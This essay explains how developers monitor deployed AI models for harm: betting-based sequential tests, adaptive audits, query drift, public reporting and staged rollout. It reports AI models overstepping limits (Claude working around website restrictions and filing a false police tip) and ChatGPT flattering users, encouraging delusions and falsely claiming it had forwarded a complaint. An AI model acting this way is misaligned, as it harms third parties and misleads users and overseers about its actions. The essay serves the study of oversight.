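A developer wants to withdraw a dangerous model as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so it will look at the results repeatedly. But an ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if the developer looks once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the developer looks after each of 20 equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 25%, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

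Tests based on betting avoid the problem. Suppose the developer has set a limit of one failure in 1,000 outputs and wants to know whether the true rate is higher, perhaps one in 100. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything on each new output. If the output is a failure, the gambler's money is multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.01 / 0.001 = 10. If it is clean, the multiplier is 0.99 / 0.999, or about 0.991. After k failures in n outputs, the gambler has

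10^k × 0.991^(n − k)

| Outputs checked | Failures | Gambler's money |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $0.40 |
| 100 | 1 | $4.10 |
| 100 | 2 | $41 |
| 500 | 2 | $1.10 |
| 1,000 | 2 | $0.01 |

If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, every bet is fair, because 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1. With fair bets, at most one gambler in 20 can ever turn $1 into $20. If more of them did, and each stopped on reaching $20, the gamblers would have more than $1 each on average, which fair bets can't produce. The developer can therefore check the money as often as it likes and raise the alarm when it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Two failures in the first 100 outputs are enough to trigger the alarm.

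The gambler has to choose a failure rate to bet on, and a poor choice can make the gambler miss a real problem. If the true rate were three in 1,000, three times the limit, a gambler who kept betting on a rate of one in 100 would almost certainly lose nearly everything in the long run and might never raise the alarm. A better strategy is to adjust the bet based on the failures seen so far.

Losing the money doesn't show that the model is safe either. To show that, the developer has to bet the other way, for example that the rate of harmful outputs is one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000. Each clean output then multiplies the money by only 1.0009, so the bet needs about 3,330 clean outputs to turn $1 into $20. A test with a fixed sample size would need about 3,000, so being able to check the results at any time requires about 11% more data.

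The guarantee assumes that each new output has at most the permitted chance of failure, whatever happened before. Several conversations with one vulnerable user would break this assumption, so a developer should sample only one conversation per user. The developer must also count only confirmed failures. The grader in the earlier example wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless outputs, and those false flags alone would use up the entire limit.

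### Searching for the weakest group

A system can meet the limit on average while doing badly on one group of queries. Auditors usually look for such groups by following their suspicions, testing more where they find errors, and stopping when they have seen enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what an auditor can conclude from this kind of search.

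The audit tests two opposing claims. The first is that the model's average score reaches a threshold q in every group that makes up at least a share ε of the inputs. The second is the auditor's claim that the search will converge on a failing group within a budget of m cases. The auditor chooses a group before each bet and bets against the first claim. If the money from these bets reaches $20, the model fails. Once the budget is spent, the auditor also starts betting against the second claim, and if the money from those bets reaches $20, the model passes.

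Zhou and colleagues proved that any test that wrongly passes at most 5% of failing models can pass at most 5% of good ones before the budget runs out, so trying to pass models early is of little use. They also proved that, as the budget grows, a pass comes to mean that no failing group exists, but only if the auditor is certain to find any such group eventually; a weaker auditor can still pass a bad model.

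The first experiment simulated a system that answered science questions and did badly on advanced chemistry. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the system. Those who learned from each result found the weakness more often, especially when they could adjust their bets and allow for a slow start. An auditor who knew the failing group in advance needed as few as 15 to 25 cases.

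The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing or drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, above the threshold of 83%, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The auditor wasn't given the categories but still learned to concentrate on the weak ones. It needed fewer cases to reject the system than the fixed plans did, except for plans that already targeted a known weakness.

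These failing groups made up at least 5% of the inputs, and their failures were common. Twenty cases can expose a group that fails 40% of the time but are unlikely to expose one that fails once in 1,000. Evaluators must also choose a standard of fairness, which the method doesn't supply. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both sides had defensible definitions of fairness, and more data would not have settled which one to use.

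### When users change what they ask

The prevalence of harm can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to one in 100 queries about medical emergencies and one in 100,000 other queries. If emergencies rise from 0.1% to 0.3% of its queries, perhaps because a newspaper recommends the chatbot, harmful answers double from about two to four in 100,000.

With the earlier notation, where P(x) is a query's share of traffic and h(x) its chance of a harmful output, and a prime marks the later period, the change is

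Σ [P′(x) − P(x)] h(x) + Σ P′(x) [h′(x) − h(x)]

The first sum comes from the users and the second from the model. A developer can separate them by giving the old and new models the same recent queries. Without this check, the developer might retrain a model that hadn't got worse, or credit a new model with an improvement caused by the school holidays.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how much real queries shift. They divided English conversations from WildChat by time, by place, and by when people started using the service and how heavily they used it. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, queries from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and queries from different places only 0.05. A few heavy users could account for some of the difference between places, but the result suggests that a developer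 launching in a new country should expect queries unlike those it has tested.

They also trained three small open models on queries from one setting and tested them in another. GPT-4o compared each model's replies with those of a copy trained on queries from the test setting, and judged which reply was better. Across 192 such settings, the models trained on a different setting lost 73% of the comparisons on average. When the two settings were different user groups, they lost 88%.

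These figures sound worse than they are. A loss rate of 73% measures how often a model lost, not by how much, and a model that is always slightly worse would lose every comparison. The judge also rated the quality of the replies, not whether they did harm. Large general-purpose models were trained on far more varied data, so drift may affect them less. The study is stronger evidence that users' queries drift than that drift makes a leading chatbot dangerous. But drift alone is enough to make last year's prevalence estimate unreliable.

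### Who reads the conversations

Correcting a grader by hand requires people to read users' private conversations, most of which are harmless. A reviewer who checks 200 flags from the example grader will find that about 183 are false alarms.

Users may not know who reads their messages or why. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT prompts, some containing sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. Safety review is a better reason to read them, but users can't tell which reason applies. Bauschard treats OpenAI's mental health figures more as proof of how much the company knows about its users than as a safety measure.

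A developer can review only messages from users who have agreed to it, as Williams and colleagues did in their replay study, but the results then describe only those users. Removing names offers limited protection when a message describes the writer's illness, job and town. Automated summaries reduce how much people read, but someone must still check some summaries against the original messages. Privacy concerns also affect the measurement, because users who learn that strangers may read their messages may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts.

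### Reports from the public

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they form a pattern. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

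Dai and colleagues base their approach on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, since some people would have developed it anyway. But there is reason to investigate when reports far exceed the number expected from the illness's usual rate, as happened with COVID-19 vaccines. For ChatGPT, they imagine that a cluster of reports about dangerous flattery would lead OpenAI to restore the previous model.

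Something like this happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, but only because so many users complained on social media. Dai and colleagues note that relying on such complaints favours problems that make good posts. Databases of AI incidents have a similar bias because they mostly collect news stories. They also cover every AI system, so they reveal little about how one product behaves. In 2025, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system like the one they propose in mainstream use for AI.

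Even a well-designed reporting system would collect a biased sample, because the number of reports depends on how likely people are to report as well as on how many are harmed. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 10,000 users wrong advice about refunds, and 500 of them report it. It also encourages 1,000 users in a delusion, and one of them reports it.

| Problem | Users affected | Reports |
|---|---|---|
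| Wrong advice about refunds | 10,000 | 500 |
| Encouraged delusion | 1,000 | 1 |

An administrator who ranked problems by the number of reports would treat the refunds as 500 times as important. People who still believe a delusion or have died don't file reports. Dai and colleagues would accept reports from users' relatives, which should help because a relative often notices the problem first. The administrator can also compare the reports with a hand-checked random sample. If the sample implies 1,000 cases a month and only one is reported, the administrator knows that roughly one case in 1,000 gets reported.

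The reporting channel should be outside the conversation. Adler found that ChatGPT had promised Brooks it would pass on his complaint and told him that his distressed language had automatically set off a critical alert.

Reports are therefore good for discovering kinds of harm that nobody thought to look for and poor for estimating how common they are.

### How delays build up

Before responding to a harmful output, a developer has to look for the harm, review what it finds and decide what to do, and each step can take longer than the harm takes to happen.

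A developer can miss harm because it isn't looking for it. OpenAI did not at first search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A developer can also miss harm by examining too little text at once. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* that some risks become clear only from a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations.

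Anthropic had a delay of this kind even in its own tests. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip did little damage because the police treated it as spam, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay is more worrying because Anthropic had started these runs itself and had no users' privacy to protect, which made them easier to monitor than the public's agents. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

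Review can become the bottleneck too. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. When flags arrive faster than people can read them, the delay grows every day. If 10,000 flags arrive daily and the reviewers can read 4,000, there will be 180,000 unread flags after 30 days, and a new one would wait 45 days if the team read them in order. The team can read the most serious flags first, but only if the grader ranks them well. It can also raise the grader's threshold, but then it will miss more cases.

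A timely warning does not always prevent harm. In June 2025, a user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, but management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account (Mother Jones, 2026). About eight months later, the user became the prime suspect in a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

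Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, argues in SFist's *ChatGPT has now been used in two high profile violent attacks* (2026) that the police, not the company, should judge whether a threat is credible. The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose 120 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are planning an attack, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 108 attackers and about 120,000 innocent people. No police force could investigate them all, and trying to would harm many of the innocent.

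This is a strong argument against forwarding every flag but a weak one in the Canadian case, where people had already read the conversations and some of them were alarmed. It is unclear what a report would have changed. According to SFist, the local police already knew the user, had visited her home over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Because of this baseline problem, the harm from OpenAI's decision cannot be measured from one case.

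### Duties to report serious incidents

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include any malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, including two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

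California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The act's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or from a loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A shooting with eight victims would probably not meet this definition, even if a chatbot had helped to plan the attack.

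The European definition is broader but harder to apply, because a developer has to judge whether its model indirectly led to a death. It is not clear that either law would have covered the false police tip, which injured nobody.

The deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer who took two months to notice a death would still meet them by reporting it the next day. The laws therefore don't shorten the time before an incident is discovered, and a developer who monitors less will have less to report.

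### Releasing a model in stages

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in 2026 and criticised the company's practice of releasing models and improving the safeguards as problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him saying that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He is right about failures that no practical test can reveal. But a developer can limit how many people each failure affects by releasing a new model to a small share of users first.

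Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, and a new model causes serious harm in one conversation in a million. The developer notices the problem after five cases and takes three days to withdraw the model.

| Share of conversations using the new model | Cases per day | Time until five cases | Cases before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5 days | 8 |
| 10% | 10 | 12 hours | 35 |
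| 100% | 100 | about an hour | 305 |

Starting with 1% of conversations avoids almost 300 cases and takes only five days longer to reveal the problem. If the developer took two months to notice, as Anthropic did with the false tip, the full release would cause about 6,000 cases and the 1% release about 60. Moving to the next stage too early would lose much of this benefit.

The first users to receive a new model should be a random sample. Volunteers and early adopters are easier to recruit, but Seegmiller and Preum's comparison of user groups suggests that these users' queries differ from everyone else's. Even a random sample can miss dependence that takes months to develop, or a harmful query that spreads only once everybody has the model. When the new model is safer than the old one, a slow rollout also leaves most users with the less safe model for longer.

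Staged release works because developers accept the first few failures in exchange for information. This reasoning doesn't hold if a single failure, such as an attack on a power grid, would be intolerable. In the betting example, one failure multiplies the gambler's money by only ten, so the alarm can't go off until there is a second failure. A developer could set the alarm to go off at the first failure, but the harm would already have happened. Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

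For failures like these, the developer has to watch for milder events that might come first. Pilots have long reported such events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which covers near misses and other unsafe situations but not accidents. Dai and colleagues' proposal is partly modeled on this system. When an agent works around a restriction on a harmless website, that is a near miss too. Near misses are common enough to count, but nobody yet knows how many to expect for each catastrophe, and a catastrophe could happen without one.
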